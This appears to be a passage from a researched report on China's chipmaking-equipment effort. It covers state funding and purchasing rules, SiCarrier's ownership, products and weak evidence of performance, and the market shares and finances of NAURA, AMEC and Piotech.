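SMIC is close to the border between the first two groups, because its largest shareholders are state-owned companies and funds. Ownership is also a poor guide to a company's role in state policy. For example, Huawei is private but leads much of China's effort to replace foreign technology.

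Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with profits from his investment company, High-Flyer, and took no outside money until 2026. Earlier reports had expected the Big Fund to lead the first round, but Liang led it himself (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*). He invested 20 billion of the about 50 billion yuan raised. Tencent put in 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion, and JD.com, NetEase and the investment firm IDG Capital 3 billion each, according to TrendForce's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* (2026), which relies on The Information's sources.

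The state entered that round through the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which contributed 1 billion yuan, or about 2%. Of the outside investors, only the state fund invested directly, with votes and no five-year restriction on selling. The others had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, received no votes in DeepSeek and cannot sell for five years. The Big Fund's third phase supplied 60 billion of the state fund's 60.06 billion yuan, according to zhangxinyue (2025).

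DeepSeek's second round, in October 2026, raised about 105.5 billion yuan and valued the company at about 615.5 billion. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* cites company records showing that the investors' partnership holds 17.3% of DeepSeek. Tencent and funds backed by CATL contributed the most, at about 9.6% of the partnership each. The state-owned telephone company China Mobile and an arm of the state-backed broker Citic Securities each contributed about 7.7%, and state-owned China Telecom contributed less. China Mobile's share comes to about 1.3% of DeepSeek. The state now has a financial interest and at least one direct vote in the company, but Liang still controls it.

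### Why a new machine needs a working fab

A toolmaker can test an etching machine on sample wafers in its own lab, but many faults appear only after months of production. A part may wear unevenly, for instance, or the chamber may start to shed particles after ten thousand wafers. A fab finds these faults by running some wafers through the new machine and others through a proven one, then comparing defects and yield. The fab reports the results to the toolmaker, which changes the design, and the fab tests the machine again. If the fab orders the improved version, the toolmaker can use the revenue to pay for the next round of development.

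The fab takes most of the risk in this process. If it makes 30,000 wafers a month, each worth $5,000, and a new machine cuts the yield by one percentage point, it loses about $1.5 million a month. A $1 million discount on the machine would not cover the first month's loss. A fab that can buy a proven machine from Lam Research has little reason to accept that loss.

US export controls removed that choice at the most advanced fabs. In a December 2025 Reuters report carried by GDN Online, a former NAURA employee said SMIC had preferred US equipment and given Chinese suppliers little chance until the 2023 restrictions. When the US company Lam Research could no longer service some of its machines, NAURA developed replacements for their worn electrostatic chucks, which hold wafers in place during processing.

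CSET describes a similar relationship at Hwatsing, which makes polishing machines. Tsinghua University's holding company and the Tianjin city government established Hwatsing in 2013. SMIC and CXMT are among the fabs that use its machines, and Hwatsing says in its annual report that the fabs' use of them helps its research and development.

### The requirement to buy Chinese machines

Export controls create demand for Chinese machines only of the kinds they block, but Chinese officials have created demand for other kinds too. Three people told Reuters that companies seeking state approval to build or expand a fab must prove, through their purchasing tenders, that at least half the equipment will be Chinese. Officials usually reject applications that fall short. One source said officials prefer a share well above 50% and eventually want 100%.

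The government has not published the rule, and the industry ministry did not respond to Reuters. According to the sources, officials allow some flexibility when supplies are short, and they relax the requirement for advanced production lines because Chinese companies do not yet make all the machines those lines need. The rule therefore most affects fabs that make older chips, where foreign machines remain legal and Chinese ones are good enough to use. A fab can also meet the target with Chinese cleaning, etching and deposition equipment while it continues to import scanners.

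Older production lines can still help a toolmaker reach more advanced ones. Two of Reuters' sources said NAURA began testing its etching machines on a 7 nm line at SMIC after using them successfully on 14 nm chips. One person credited the 50% rule with speeding up this work. But US restrictions on the best foreign etchers had already given SMIC a strong reason to help NAURA, so the effect of the rule is hard to separate from that of the export controls.

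Orders also cannot create a machine that nobody in China knows how to build. State-affiliated buyers placed a record 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth about 850 million yuan. The orders averaged about $290,000 each, while an advanced ASML scanner costs tens of millions of dollars, so most must have been for parts or much simpler machines.

### Official steps against buying Nvidia chips

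The state has put similar pressure on AI companies. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for China. Nvidia denied the allegations. The Financial Times reported in September that the regulator had told large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

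In November 2025, Reuters reported that the government had barred foreign AI chips from new data centres that receive state money. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them. The same month, the Financial Times reported that some local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. These chips generally need more power for the same work, so the subsidy offsets one of their main disadvantages.

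Officials have been less strict about the more powerful H200. Reuters reported in January 2026 that customs officers had told agents not to bring it in, then later that month that the government had approved a first batch. Apart from the summons in July 2025, most of these steps are known only through unnamed sources. The steps suggest that the government wants to reserve orders for Huawei and other Chinese designers without leaving its AI companies short of computing power.

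A large AI company can help a chip designer the way a fab helps a toolmaker. Its engineers find software faults, report which calculations run slowly and say what the next chip needs. This work takes time they could have spent on their own models.

### Failed projects, overcrowding and mergers

Public funding for China's chip effort has reached an estimated $150 billion since 2014, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. China planned for domestic production to supply 70% of its chips by the end of 2025 but missed that target by a wide margin.

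Some state money went to companies that failed. Hongxin Semiconductor (HSMC) planned a fab in Wuhan costing about 128 billion yuan, but ran out of money and closed in 2021 without selling a chip. Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed group, borrowed heavily to buy other companies and defaulted on its bonds in 2020. In 2025, a court gave its former chairman a suspended death sentence for corruption.

In July 2022, anti-corruption investigators opened cases against the Big Fund's president and a former head of the company that managed the fund's investments. Caixin Global (2024) described the fund's third phase as a reset after those investigations.

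State support has also drawn too many companies into the same products. "Every type of equipment used in every process is crowded with developers," said Wang Zhiyue, secretary-general of the equipment makers' association, in Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say*. Wang counted about ten developers of lithography machines and often more than ten or even twenty in other categories. Most offer similar products and compete on price. The overlap is greatest in packaging and testing equipment and smaller in wafer-processing machines, which take more money and time to develop.

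An assured customer helps a toolmaker less when many suppliers make the same machine. A fab can spare only so many wafers and engineers for trials, so if it divides them among ten similar etching machines, each toolmaker learns more slowly. Price wars also leave less money for research. Wu Kai, an organizer of an equipment trade fair, considers such crowding normal for a young industry, because many companies had to try before any could break the foreign monopoly. That may justify several early attempts at each machine, but it is a weaker reason to keep twenty suppliers once a few have working products.

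The larger companies have begun to buy smaller ones:

- NAURA took a controlling stake in Kingsemi, which makes photoresist tracks, in May 2026. In October NAURA began a full takeover of Beijing Nuohe Jianwei Equipment.
- AMEC bought control of Hangzhou Sizone, a maker of polishing machines, in May.
- Piotech announced in June that it planned to buy control of Wuxi Shangji, which makes etching and deposition equipment, as Liu (2026), in *China chip toolmakers move to consolidate in self-reliance drive*, reported. The parties had not yet agreed a price.

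These purchases mainly widen the buyers' product ranges, so they do less to reduce the number of companies making the same type of machine. Wang expects the industry to take three to five years to resolve its overcrowding, with the top three companies in each category gaining a clear lead.

China's first quality standard for chipmaking equipment and components, released on November 24, 2026, may help fabs choose among suppliers. NAURA led more than 50 experts who spent three years writing it, and SMIC, CXMT, AMEC and Piotech took part. Yicai Global reports that it covers design, purchasing, manufacturing, delivery and service. Common requirements could save each fab from checking every supplier's procedures from scratch. But the standard covers how companies manage quality, so a fab still has to run a machine in production to learn how it affects yield.

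## SiCarrier: ownership, products and evidence of performance

SiCarrier has state funding and close ties to Huawei, but like any toolmaker it also needs fabs willing to use its machines in production. Few people outside the industry had heard of the company before March 2025, when it presented about 30 machines at SEMICON China, a trade fair in Shanghai. People in the industry began calling it the DeepSeek of semiconductors, according to *新凯来将亮相2026湾芯展 半导体装备赛道再引关注* (刘, 2026). Its catalogue and patents make its ambitions clear, but there is much less evidence of how well its machines work.

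### Ownership

The parent company is Shenzhen SiCarrier Technologies. A subsidiary, Shenzhen SiCarrier Industry Machines, exhibits the machines at trade fairs. Most accounts date SiCarrier to 2021, but some give 2022, which is probably the year the subsidiary opened.

The city of Shenzhen owns SiCarrier through Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group. In October 2026, 东方财富网's *实探2026湾芯展* (2026) cited company data showing that the parent had registered capital of 1.5 billion yuan and that the city's state-assets commission still owned all of it through other companies. Huawei therefore owns no part of the parent, and in May 2025 it told Reuters reporters Pan, Zhu and colleagues that it was not affiliated with SiCarrier.

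### Ties to Huawei and its fabs

SiCarrier's reported ties to Huawei involve staff and research rather than shares. The clearest example is Li Zhoujian, who heads SiCarrier's measurement and inspection business. *China's new chip tool champion SiCarrier offers self-reliance hope amid US restrictions* (Chen, 2025) identifies Li as a Huawei veteran and a current member of Huawei's Representatives' Commission, which acts for the employees who hold its shares.

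Other accounts rely on unnamed sources. Industry executives told Pan and colleagues that SiCarrier grew out of a Huawei unit that made chipmaking tools. One source said Huawei had also lent SiCarrier several people from HiSilicon, its chip design arm. Tom's Hardware's *China's SiCarrier challenges U.S. and EU with full-spectrum of chipmaking equipment* cites a Nikkei report that Huawei had a large team for chip manufacturing and equipment and was working with SiCarrier to find technical problems across production lines. These accounts are all consistent with Huawei's denial if "affiliated" means having a shared owner.

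SiCarrier recruits senior engineers from ASML and Applied Materials, according to Nikkei. All About Industries' *SiCarrier electrifies Semicon China* (2025) adds that several senior engineers came from Huawei and SMIC. Experienced engineers can help a new company avoid repeating old mistakes, but its equipment still needs months of testing in a fab.

Some fabs are reluctant to provide that testing because of SiCarrier's connection to Huawei. A fab's recipes (the temperatures, pressures, gas flows and timings of each step) are among its most valuable secrets, and the engineers who tune a machine for the fab can learn them. Three sources told Pan and colleagues that foundries worried about their secrets reaching Huawei through SiCarrier. One said SiCarrier would have to separate completely from Huawei to grow large, and even then would need several years to test and improve its products.

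Fabs that already work with Huawei have less to fear. Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group also backs two of them, PengXinWei and SwaySure. Tom's Hardware suggested that SiCarrier and Huawei might be planning a production line that uses only Chinese machines, though it said the first such fab could be years away. Fabs linked to Huawei could give SiCarrier the trials it needs, but their orders would be weaker evidence of quality than orders from a fab with no connection to Huawei.

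### Terms of the Entity List entry

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), which took effect on December 2, 2024, names SiCarrier's parent company and its machinery subsidiary, listed as "Xinkailai", from the company's Chinese name. It also names Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai lithography start-up in which SiCarrier holds shares.

BIS gave the same reason for all three, a significant risk that they would help Huawei support the Chinese government's goal of producing advanced chips at home for military modernization. The licence requirement covers everything subject to US export rules, with a presumption of denial.

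In the same notice, BIS applied a stricter measure to SwaySure and another Shenzhen company, Pengxinxu, extending its controls to more foreign-made goods. It did not apply this measure to the three companies, including SiCarrier, so a Japanese or European company that supplies SiCarrier with parts containing little American content mainly has to follow its own government's rules. The listing is evidence of what US officials feared SiCarrier would do, but BIS published nothing with it about how the machines perform.

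### The machines announced in 2025

SiCarrier's catalogue is unusually wide for a young company, covering most of the machines in a fab but omitting lithography scanners. Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *SZ firm makes impressive debut at semiconductor fair* (2025), a local newspaper article on a city government site, lists five new kinds of process machine and the company's inspection equipment. The table adds catalogue details from Tom's Hardware.

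| Machine | What it does | Claimed use or node |
|---|---|---|
| Epitaxy | Grows a crystal layer that continues the crystal beneath it | "Advanced nodes", and chips made of materials other than silicon |
| Atomic layer deposition | Builds a film one layer of atoms at a time | "Sub-5-nanometer" precision films, including transistor gates |
| Physical vapour deposition | Moves atoms from a solid source onto the wafer | Whole-wafer films and metal contacts; no node given |
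| Chemical vapour deposition | Grows a film from reacting gases | A broad range of processes; no node given |
| Etching | Carves the printed pattern into a film | No node given |
| Photoresist track | Coats the wafer for lithography and develops the image | 14 nm and below |
| Inspection and measurement | Finds defects and measures films and surfaces | No node given for individual machines |

These claims are imprecise. "Sub-5-nanometer" could refer to the process node or to the thickness of the film itself, and films a few nanometres thick are also used in older chips. Tom's Hardware found that the catalogue often mentioned "advanced process nodes" and "future advanced nodes" without linking the machines to specific manufacturing processes.

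SiCarrier's inspection tools include optical machines that check bare and patterned wafers for defects, and an atomic force microscope, which scans the surface with a very fine tip. Other instruments measure a film's thickness, composition and crystal structure. SiCarrier also offers electrical testers, but most are for power semiconductors, which control electric current in products such as cars and chargers.

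Accounts differed on how many of the machines were ready. Du Lijun, who heads the process equipment business, said at the fair that the diffusion, etching and thin-film machines supported mass production and were ready for advanced processors and memory. Another employee told a Chinese newspaper that every machine in the range had reached mass production. But All About Industries reported that SiCarrier's stand showed only photographs of the machines, and that by the company's own account some process steps had not reached mass production.

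The phrase "mass production" may cause some of the confusion. A toolmaker can use it to mean that it is able to build a machine in quantity, while a fab manager usually wants to know whether other fabs run the machine continuously on wafers they intend to sell. Two people told Pan and colleagues that most of SiCarrier's range was still in development and not ready for production. Analysts at the broker Bernstein thought it "nearly impossible" for such a young company to have developed and fully tested so many complex machines. If the executives are right that SiCarrier started inside Huawei, it would have had more time than its founding date suggests, but it would still have needed to test its machines at customers' fabs.

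Pan and colleagues reviewed 92 Chinese patents that the parent and its subsidiary filed between October 2022 and March 2025. They found designs for etching, deposition and measurement machines, software that uses AI to recognize defects on wafers, parts for DUV scanners, and methods of multiple patterning. The range was wider than NAURA's or AMEC's. One SiCarrier patent, which drew attention in 2023, describes a way to make 5 nm chips with DUV machines. The filings are good evidence of where SiCarrier does research but not of what a fab can buy, because an inventor can patent a method without showing that it gives an acceptable yield.

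### Test instruments and design software

SiCarrier has also entered two neighbouring businesses. One is test instruments for electronics, which its subsidiary Wanliyan makes. At a Shenzhen trade fair in 2025, Wanliyan presented an oscilloscope that displays how electrical signals of up to 90 gigahertz change over time. 刘 reports a claim that it raised the performance of Chinese oscilloscopes by 500%. In September 2026 Wanliyan added a 110-gigahertz network analyser, a tester for very fast data networks and an analyser for optical signals.

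Another subsidiary, Qiyunfang, released two design programs in 2025 that the company says can cut hardware development time by 40%. Both businesses could help Huawei and other Chinese electronics companies replace foreign products. For example, engineers use oscilloscopes to check the high-speed links between chips. But these instruments do not process wafers, so their success would not make up for weak etching or deposition machines.

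### The 2025 share sale

In May 2025, two people told Pan and colleagues that SiCarrier was seeking $2.8 billion in its first fundraising. One of them said the Shenzhen government wanted to sell about 25% of a SiCarrier unit at a valuation of 80 billion yuan ($11 billion). That stake would be worth about 20 billion yuan, which matches the amount sought. Most of the money would go to research. State-owned companies, state funds and private investment firms had shown interest.

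The unit did not include the lithography business, and the sources did not explain why. The business may have been too secret to open to investors, or too far from earning money.

It is unclear whether the sale went through. Pan and colleagues' source expected it to finish within weeks, but SiCarrier has not announced a result. The ownership data from October 2026 do not settle the question, because the city could keep all of the parent company while outside investors bought shares in a subsidiary. The valuation was an asking price, so unless investors paid it, it is little evidence of what they thought the machines were worth.

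### The company's progress in 2026

SiCarrier returned to the Shenzhen fair in October 2026. 东方财富网 found small models of the company's machines on its stand. The display was similar to the previous year's and again included no lithography equipment. A staff member said the company was focusing on process, inspection and measurement equipment.

The brochure included two machines that were not on earlier product lists, according to 东方财富网's *2026湾芯展参展企业数量同比增长66%至上千家 新凯来公开两款新设备* (2026). One inspects photomasks for defects, which can repeat in every image printed with the mask. It is intended for mask makers and for fabs that check masks on delivery and periodically afterwards. The other scans wafers with several electron beams at once and uses AI to detect, locate and classify defects. Electron beams can reveal smaller flaws than light can, as well as some electrical faults, but a single beam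 scans a wafer slowly. Using several could make the method fast enough for regular use in production.

Staff said SiCarrier had released everything in the brochure, which does not mean the products had been sold. Neither account of the fair includes customer names, or speeds or detection rates for the new machines. SiCarrier says it now has research branches in Shanghai, Wuhan and Beijing and is opening service centres abroad.

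### Evidence of sales and production

Chinese foundries have bought SiCarrier's machines, partly to show support for a government venture, according to Pan and colleagues' sources. Such sales show that SiCarrier has delivered machines, but they are weak evidence that the foundries preferred its machines to competitors'.

The most encouraging outside assessment is of SiCarrier's inspection and measurement machines. The research firm TechInsights found that some had already succeeded commercially with leading Chinese fabs, according to the public summary of its *China Analysis* (2025). The summary does not name the fabs or machines and gives no performance figures. Two of Pan and colleagues' sources also thought SiCarrier had its best chance in this market, because no Chinese company dominated it.

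TrendForce's *China's SiCarrier's Bold Roadmap* (2025), citing the financial news site anue, reported that some of SiCarrier's etching machines were already in use on production lines for power semiconductors and that the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong were customers. Power chips generally have much larger features than AI chips, so etching them is an easier test. The same report said SiCarrier expected to announce its first commercial orders by the fourth quarter of 2025, so SMIC and Hua Hong may have had machines on trial rather than under normal purchase contracts.

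| Machines | Shown at a fair | Delivered to a fab | Used in volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection and measurement | Yes, as photographs or models | Yes, according to TechInsights | Likely for some, since TechInsights reports commercial success |
| Etching | Yes, as photographs or models | Yes, according to TrendForce | Reported only for power semiconductors |
| Deposition and epitaxy | Yes, as photographs or models | Unclear; reports of sales do not specify | Claimed by the company for thin-film machines |
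| Lithography, through Yuliangsheng | No | On trial at SMIC in 2025 | Not at the time of the trial |

None of these accounts includes independent measurements. A fab choosing an etching machine would want to know how evenly it etches across a wafer, how many particles it leaves behind, how many wafers it processes per hour and how often it breaks down. For an inspection machine, the fab would need to know how many real defects it misses and how many false alarms it raises. SMIC or Hua Hong could have such figures for the machines they tested, but fabs rarely publish them.

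### The 28 nm lithography machine

SiCarrier said on its WeChat channel in 2025 that it had lithography machines for 300 mm wafers and the 28 nm node, according to All About Industries. Nikkei also reported that the company had such machines. Neither report included a demonstration or test results.

Better evidence came in September 2025, when the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion DUV scanner from Yuliangsheng, a company in which SiCarrier held shares. TrendForce's *SMIC Said to Test Chinese-Made DUV Lithography Tool from SiCarrier Affiliate* (2025) describes a 28 nm machine that SMIC aimed to use with multiple patterning to make 7 nm chips. Early results were promising, but such machines usually need at least a year of adjustment before they are stable enough for production. So a 28 nm machine existed, but it had not yet been shown to make chips in volume. SiCarrier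 was also investing in EUV, where the work was at an early stage.

At the 2025 fair SiCarrier described its products as "100 per cent domestically controllable", though a machine can be "controllable" without every part being Chinese. Li Zhoujian said the core components of the company's inspection machines were fully Chinese. Neither claim covered Yuliangsheng's scanner, which still had some imported parts, although Yuliangsheng was trying to replace them. Foreign suppliers could therefore still matter to SiCarrier's lithography plans.

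Another company, Shanghai Aishengna, has since taken the lead. It absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and the older lithography company SMEE, according to a single unnamed source in a July 2026 Reuters report carried by Euronext. Company records list two shareholders, both state-owned, and SiCarrier is not one of them. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five immersion scanners and that fabs were beginning to test them. SiCarrier may have contributed through Yuliangsheng's engineers, but Aishengna delivered the scanners. It is unclear what SiCarrier's stake in Yuliangsheng is now worth or who controls the scanner's design.

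Huawei is still involved in lithography through a separate route. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Huawei funds Chinese lithography suppliers and pushes SMIC to use their machines.

### The promise of "compatible" machines by 2026

TrendForce, citing anue, reported in March 2025 that SiCarrier planned to launch an upgraded lithography machine by 2026 that would be compatible with ASML and Applied Materials. Some coverage treated this as a plan to match those companies' technology, which makes little sense for Applied Materials because it does not sell lithography scanners.

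SiCarrier's market director, Zhao Min, described a more modest aim, saying that a team was working to make the company's equipment fully compatible with the machines Chinese fabs already used. A compatible etcher, for example, would accept wafers from the same carriers, exchange data with the fab's control software and produce results that suited the next machine in the line. Compatibility would make it easier for a fab to try one SiCarrier machine at a time, but that machine could still be slower, less precise or less reliable than the one it replaced.

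The anue report also deserves some caution. It names Chen Dong as SiCarrier's chief technology officer, while China's Securities Times names Dai Jun as technology chief and says Dai is also a director of SMIC. The discrepancy is odd in reports published within days of each other, though both could be right if the titles refer to different companies in the group.

The accounts of the October 2026 fair do not mention a new compatible platform or SiCarrier meeting the target. The company could have improved compatibility without announcing it, since such work would appear mostly in fabs' software and operating procedures. The accounts would have been much more likely to mention the launch of a scanner comparable to ASML's.

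### Limits of SiCarrier as evidence of Chinese capability

SiCarrier is good evidence that China has the engineers and public money to develop many kinds of chipmaking machine at once. It has also sold inspection and measurement equipment, where Chinese companies had been weak. Even a few good machines of this kind could help fabs that have trouble buying from KLA.

SiCarrier's broad catalogue is weak evidence that a Chinese fab could make advanced AI chips without foreign machines, because the best evidence of performance covers only a few of the machines a production line needs. The breadth may also slow the company down, because each machine needs its own engineers and fab trials, and some fabs are wary of Huawei.

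SiCarrier has not published its sales by type of machine or how many of its machines are running in production, and Huawei has not said how much SiCarrier equipment its partner fabs use. Repeat orders from fabs without ties to Huawei would be the most useful new evidence, because a first order can be a trial or a political gesture, while a fab that reorders a machine has already seen how it affects yield.

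## Chinese and Western tools for etching, deposition and inspection

NAURA, AMEC and Piotech, unlike SiCarrier, are listed companies that report results every quarter. Their accounts and those of their American competitors show more clearly how far Chinese machines have replaced foreign ones outside lithography. Chinese toolmakers have gained most in etching, stripping and polishing. They had almost no share of world sales of atomic layer deposition tools in 2024, and KLA still leads in inspection.

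### What a fab needs from a machine

An etching or deposition machine has to produce the same result everywhere on a wafer 300 mm wide. A film in an advanced transistor may be only 2 nanometres thick, or about ten atoms. If the machine lays down one fewer layer of atoms at the edge of the wafer than at the centre, the film at the edge is about 10% thinner and the transistors there behave differently. The machine also has to repeat the same result on every wafer. A fab with thirty machines of the same model needs all thirty to match, because it sends each wafer to whichever is free.

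Dry etching machines turn a gas into plasma, a mixture of charged and reactive particles, and an electric field drives the charged ones straight down into the film. Memory chips need very deep, narrow holes. At a depth-to-width ratio of 60:1, a hole 100 nanometres wide is 6 micrometres deep. The particles have to reach the bottom and the waste has to escape without the hole bending or widening. AMEC's 60:1 machines are now standard on customers' production lines and its 90:1 machines have passed validation, according to 中财网's *中微公司高深宽比刻蚀突破 DRAM订单加速放量* (2026), a summary of brokers' research.

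Reliability matters as much as precision. If a machine works 80% of the time instead of 90%, the fab has to buy nine machines to do the work of eight, and find room for the extra one. Unplanned stops are worse, since a wafer can spoil while it waits between steps.

A fab can judge most of this only by using the machine. Validation at a customer's fab usually takes 3 to 24 months, according to 张 (2026) in *半导体设备企业三季报*. Piotech takes another three to six months to deliver a machine after the order. A toolmaker may therefore wait six months to two and a half years after an order before it can record the revenue.

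### Why etching was easier to enter than atomic layer deposition or inspection

Fabs etch wafers at every process node, so a new toolmaker can start with etchers for older chips, where small errors matter less, and move to newer chips as its machines improve. A fab can also check an etcher's results with the measuring tools it already owns. If a trench is too shallow, engineers can change the gas mixture, pressure or power and try again.

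AMEC, founded in 2004, has had two decades to learn in this way. *中微公司前三季营收首破百亿，净利暴涨超241%* (杨, 2026) reports that by the end of September 2026, more than 9,300 of AMEC's chambers (the sealed vessels in which a machine treats wafers) were in volume production on over 220 lines in China and abroad. China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026) put the total at 8,800 at the end of June, so fabs added roughly 500 in three months. AMEC claims that one of its etchers achieves control to 0.2 nanometres, about the width of an atom. The number of chambers in use is better evidence of how well its machines work, because fabs would not keep adding machines that ruined their wafers.

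China gained its position in the dry stripping of photoresist partly through an acquisition. Beijing E-Town, a state-owned investor, bought the American company Mattson in 2016, and Mattson is now the largest supplier of these machines. But CSET estimates that the market was worth only about $300 million in 2024, compared with $18.5 billion for dry etching. CSET considers polishing machines less complex than other fabrication tools, which helps explain how Hwatsing gained ground on Applied Materials so quickly.

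Toolmakers have less chance to practise atomic layer deposition on simple chips, because fabs need its precision most in advanced ones. The machine lets in one gas, which sticks to the surface in a single layer, then flushes out the rest and lets in a second gas that reacts with the first. It may repeat this dozens of times to build a film a few nanometres thick. The valves must open and close in a fraction of a second, and any leftover gas spoils control of the film.

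When an inspection tool misses a defect, the fab finds out only when the chip fails, perhaps weeks later, whereas it can measure the marks left by a bad etcher. Finding a 20-nanometre particle on a 300 mm wafer is like finding a small coin on a disc 300 kilometres across, and the tool must do it quickly while ignoring harmless variations in the pattern. To train the software to distinguish these variations from defects, the toolmaker needs many wafers with real defects from advanced production lines, and KLA has had far more access to those than any Chinese company.

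Chinese companies have made progress in deposition and inspection since 2024, from a small base. Leadmicro, which makes atomic layer deposition and other deposition tools, increased its revenue from chipmaking equipment by 90% year on year to 998 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, according to 中财网's *微导纳米半导体收入占比过半 订单饱满驱动盈利拐点* (2026). It had orders for at least 4.4 billion yuan more. Skyverse, which makes inspection and measurement tools, still lost 95 million yuan over the same nine months, although 张 reports that customers were gradually approving its newer machines.

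### China's share of world sales

The best comparison across types of machine comes from CSET, which calculated each country's share of world sales from 2019 to 2024.

| Type of machine | Chinese share of world sales, 2024 | Change since 2019, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Dry stripping | 35% | +17 |
| Dry etching | 11% | +9 |
| Polishing | Almost 11% in 2023 | +8 |
| Physical vapour deposition | 10% | +9 |
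| Chemical vapour deposition | 7% | +6 |
| Atomic layer deposition | Under 1% | No gain |

Two or three companies account for most of these gains. NAURA and AMEC each had around 5% of the dry etching market in 2024. NAURA alone raised China's share of physical vapour deposition from 1% to 10%. Piotech added four percentage points in chemical vapour deposition, nearly all in the last two years. American companies still had 86% of the market for physical vapour deposition and 78% for chemical vapour deposition.

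China also had 7% of the market for wafer-processing tools designed for advanced packaging. Its largest share, 69%, was in testers for simple chips, where the technical barriers are lower.

CSET's data come from TechInsights, which asks companies for their revenue and fills gaps with public information and modelling. The figures leave out machines that a conglomerate builds for its own fabs, and they don't record where each machine went. CSET warns that market share is a lagging indicator and a poor measure of whether a company has a specific capability. Share can be low for a toolmaker with an excellent new etcher that fabs are still testing, or high for one that sells many basic machines for old chips.

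### The share of machines in Chinese fabs

The Chinese share is much higher at fabs in China. Wang's figure of 35% of installed machines for 2025 was up from about 25% in 2024. It is consistent with CSET's figures because Chinese toolmakers sell mainly at home. For example, if Chinese fabs bought 40% of the world's machines and 35% of those came from Chinese suppliers, the suppliers would have 14% of the world market, assuming they sold nothing abroad.

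The 35% probably refers to machines installed during the year rather than all the machines in the fabs. With half of all new machines Chinese, the fabs would have had to install two-thirds as many machines as they already owned to raise the Chinese share of all their machines from 25% to 35% in one year.

The 35% figure is also more plausible as a count of machines than as a share of spending. China spent $49.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, according to figures 张 cites from the industry association SEMI, and 35% of that would be about $17 billion. But the 2026 accounts of NAURA, AMEC and Piotech give growth rates which imply that the three together sold about 40 billion yuan of products, or less than $6 billion, in the first nine months of 2025. Smaller Chinese companies would have had to sell at least as much as these three for the year's total to reach $17 billion. A count gives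 a cleaning machine the same weight as a scanner that costs many times more, so it overstates Chinese suppliers' share of spending.

Both measures show rapid growth, but not how many Chinese machines work on advanced production lines. The official requirement to buy Chinese equipment most affects fabs that make older chips, so much of the growth may have happened there.

### NAURA, AMEC and Piotech

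| Company | Main machines | Revenue, January–September 2026 | Growth on a year earlier | Growth in the third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAURA | Etching, deposition, heat treatment, cleaning, ion implantation, tracks, bonding | 31.5 billion yuan | 15% | 1% |
| AMEC | Etching, deposition, polishing | 10.3 billion yuan | 28% | 17% |
| Piotech | Deposition | 5.2 billion yuan | 24% | 2% |

NAURA's revenue growth slowed from 25% in the first half of 2026 (Li, 2026, *China chip equipment maker Naura posts 25% revenue growth*) to 1% in the third quarter. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell from 41.4% to 39.4% over the first nine months. According to 证券时报's *订单规模扩大 半导体设备商业绩频报喜* (2026), NAURA said this was because it had to keep upgrading parts in new machines that customers were still testing, and because it gave discounts to some customers that bought in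 bulk. Both are normal costs of winning market share, but they show that even with state support, the largest Chinese toolmaker still has to pay for customers' trials.

AMEC is smaller and more specialised. It has developed 54 types of machine, including 26 for etching and 24 for deposition. China Daily reports that AMEC's chairman, Yin Zhiyao, wants to raise the total above 100 and cover more than 60% of high-end equipment categories within five years, partly by buying other companies. AMEC says it can now develop a new product in two years or less. That may be realistic for a variation on an existing etcher, but the customer's trials take additional time.

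Memory makers placed about 60% of AMEC's new orders, according to 中财网, and orders from DRAM makers grew faster than its orders overall. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used in AI chips is made of DRAM. AMEC had also shipped more than 500 machines for depositing tungsten films, which fabs use for wiring and contacts.

Piotech's gross margin rose by about eight percentage points over the first nine months. The company attributed this to larger production volumes and to new machines that had reached volume use. Its revenue grew only 2% in the third quarter. Everbright Securities, a broker cited by 张, attributed the slow growth to a strong quarter the year before and a change in the mix of machines customers formally accepted.

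Profits at AMEC and Piotech are a poor guide to how well their machines sell. 每日经济新闻's *中微公司：第三季度净利润同比增长159%* (2026) reported that AMEC's net profit rose 241% to 4.13 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, but that it made about 1.94 billion yuan before tax on its shareholdings in other companies. Selling some of its Piotech shares brought in 953 million. Piotech's profit more than quadrupled to 2.43 billion yuan, but its gains on financial assets were about 1.62 billion higher than the year before. Rising share prices produced much of the profit growth at both companies, and falling prices could reverse it.

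### Full order books and missing parts

The AI boom has raised demand for chipmaking machines everywhere. Worldwide shipments reached a record $40.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 23% on a year earlier, according to SEMI. In China, AI companies need more domestic processors, and memory makers are expanding while prices are high. In *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*, Li (2026) reported record orders for etching, deposition, cleaning and electroplating machines.

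AMEC had orders worth more than 18 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to 张, and had filled its delivery schedule into the first half of 2027. Those orders equal about 16 months of sales at its recent rate. ACM Shanghai, which is best known for cleaning machines, had orders worth 17.1 billion yuan in late September, 88% more than a year earlier.

The boom also helps Chinese toolmakers by keeping their foreign competitors busy. Applied Materials is building more factory capacity to meet demand. A Chinese fab that expects a long wait for a foreign machine has a reason to test a local one, even if it can legally buy the foreign one. Piotech's delivery time of three to six months is an advantage if the fab wants to expand while memory prices are high. Once the fab has spent months testing and adjusting the Chinese machine, it has less reason to return to a foreign supplier when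 the wait shortens.

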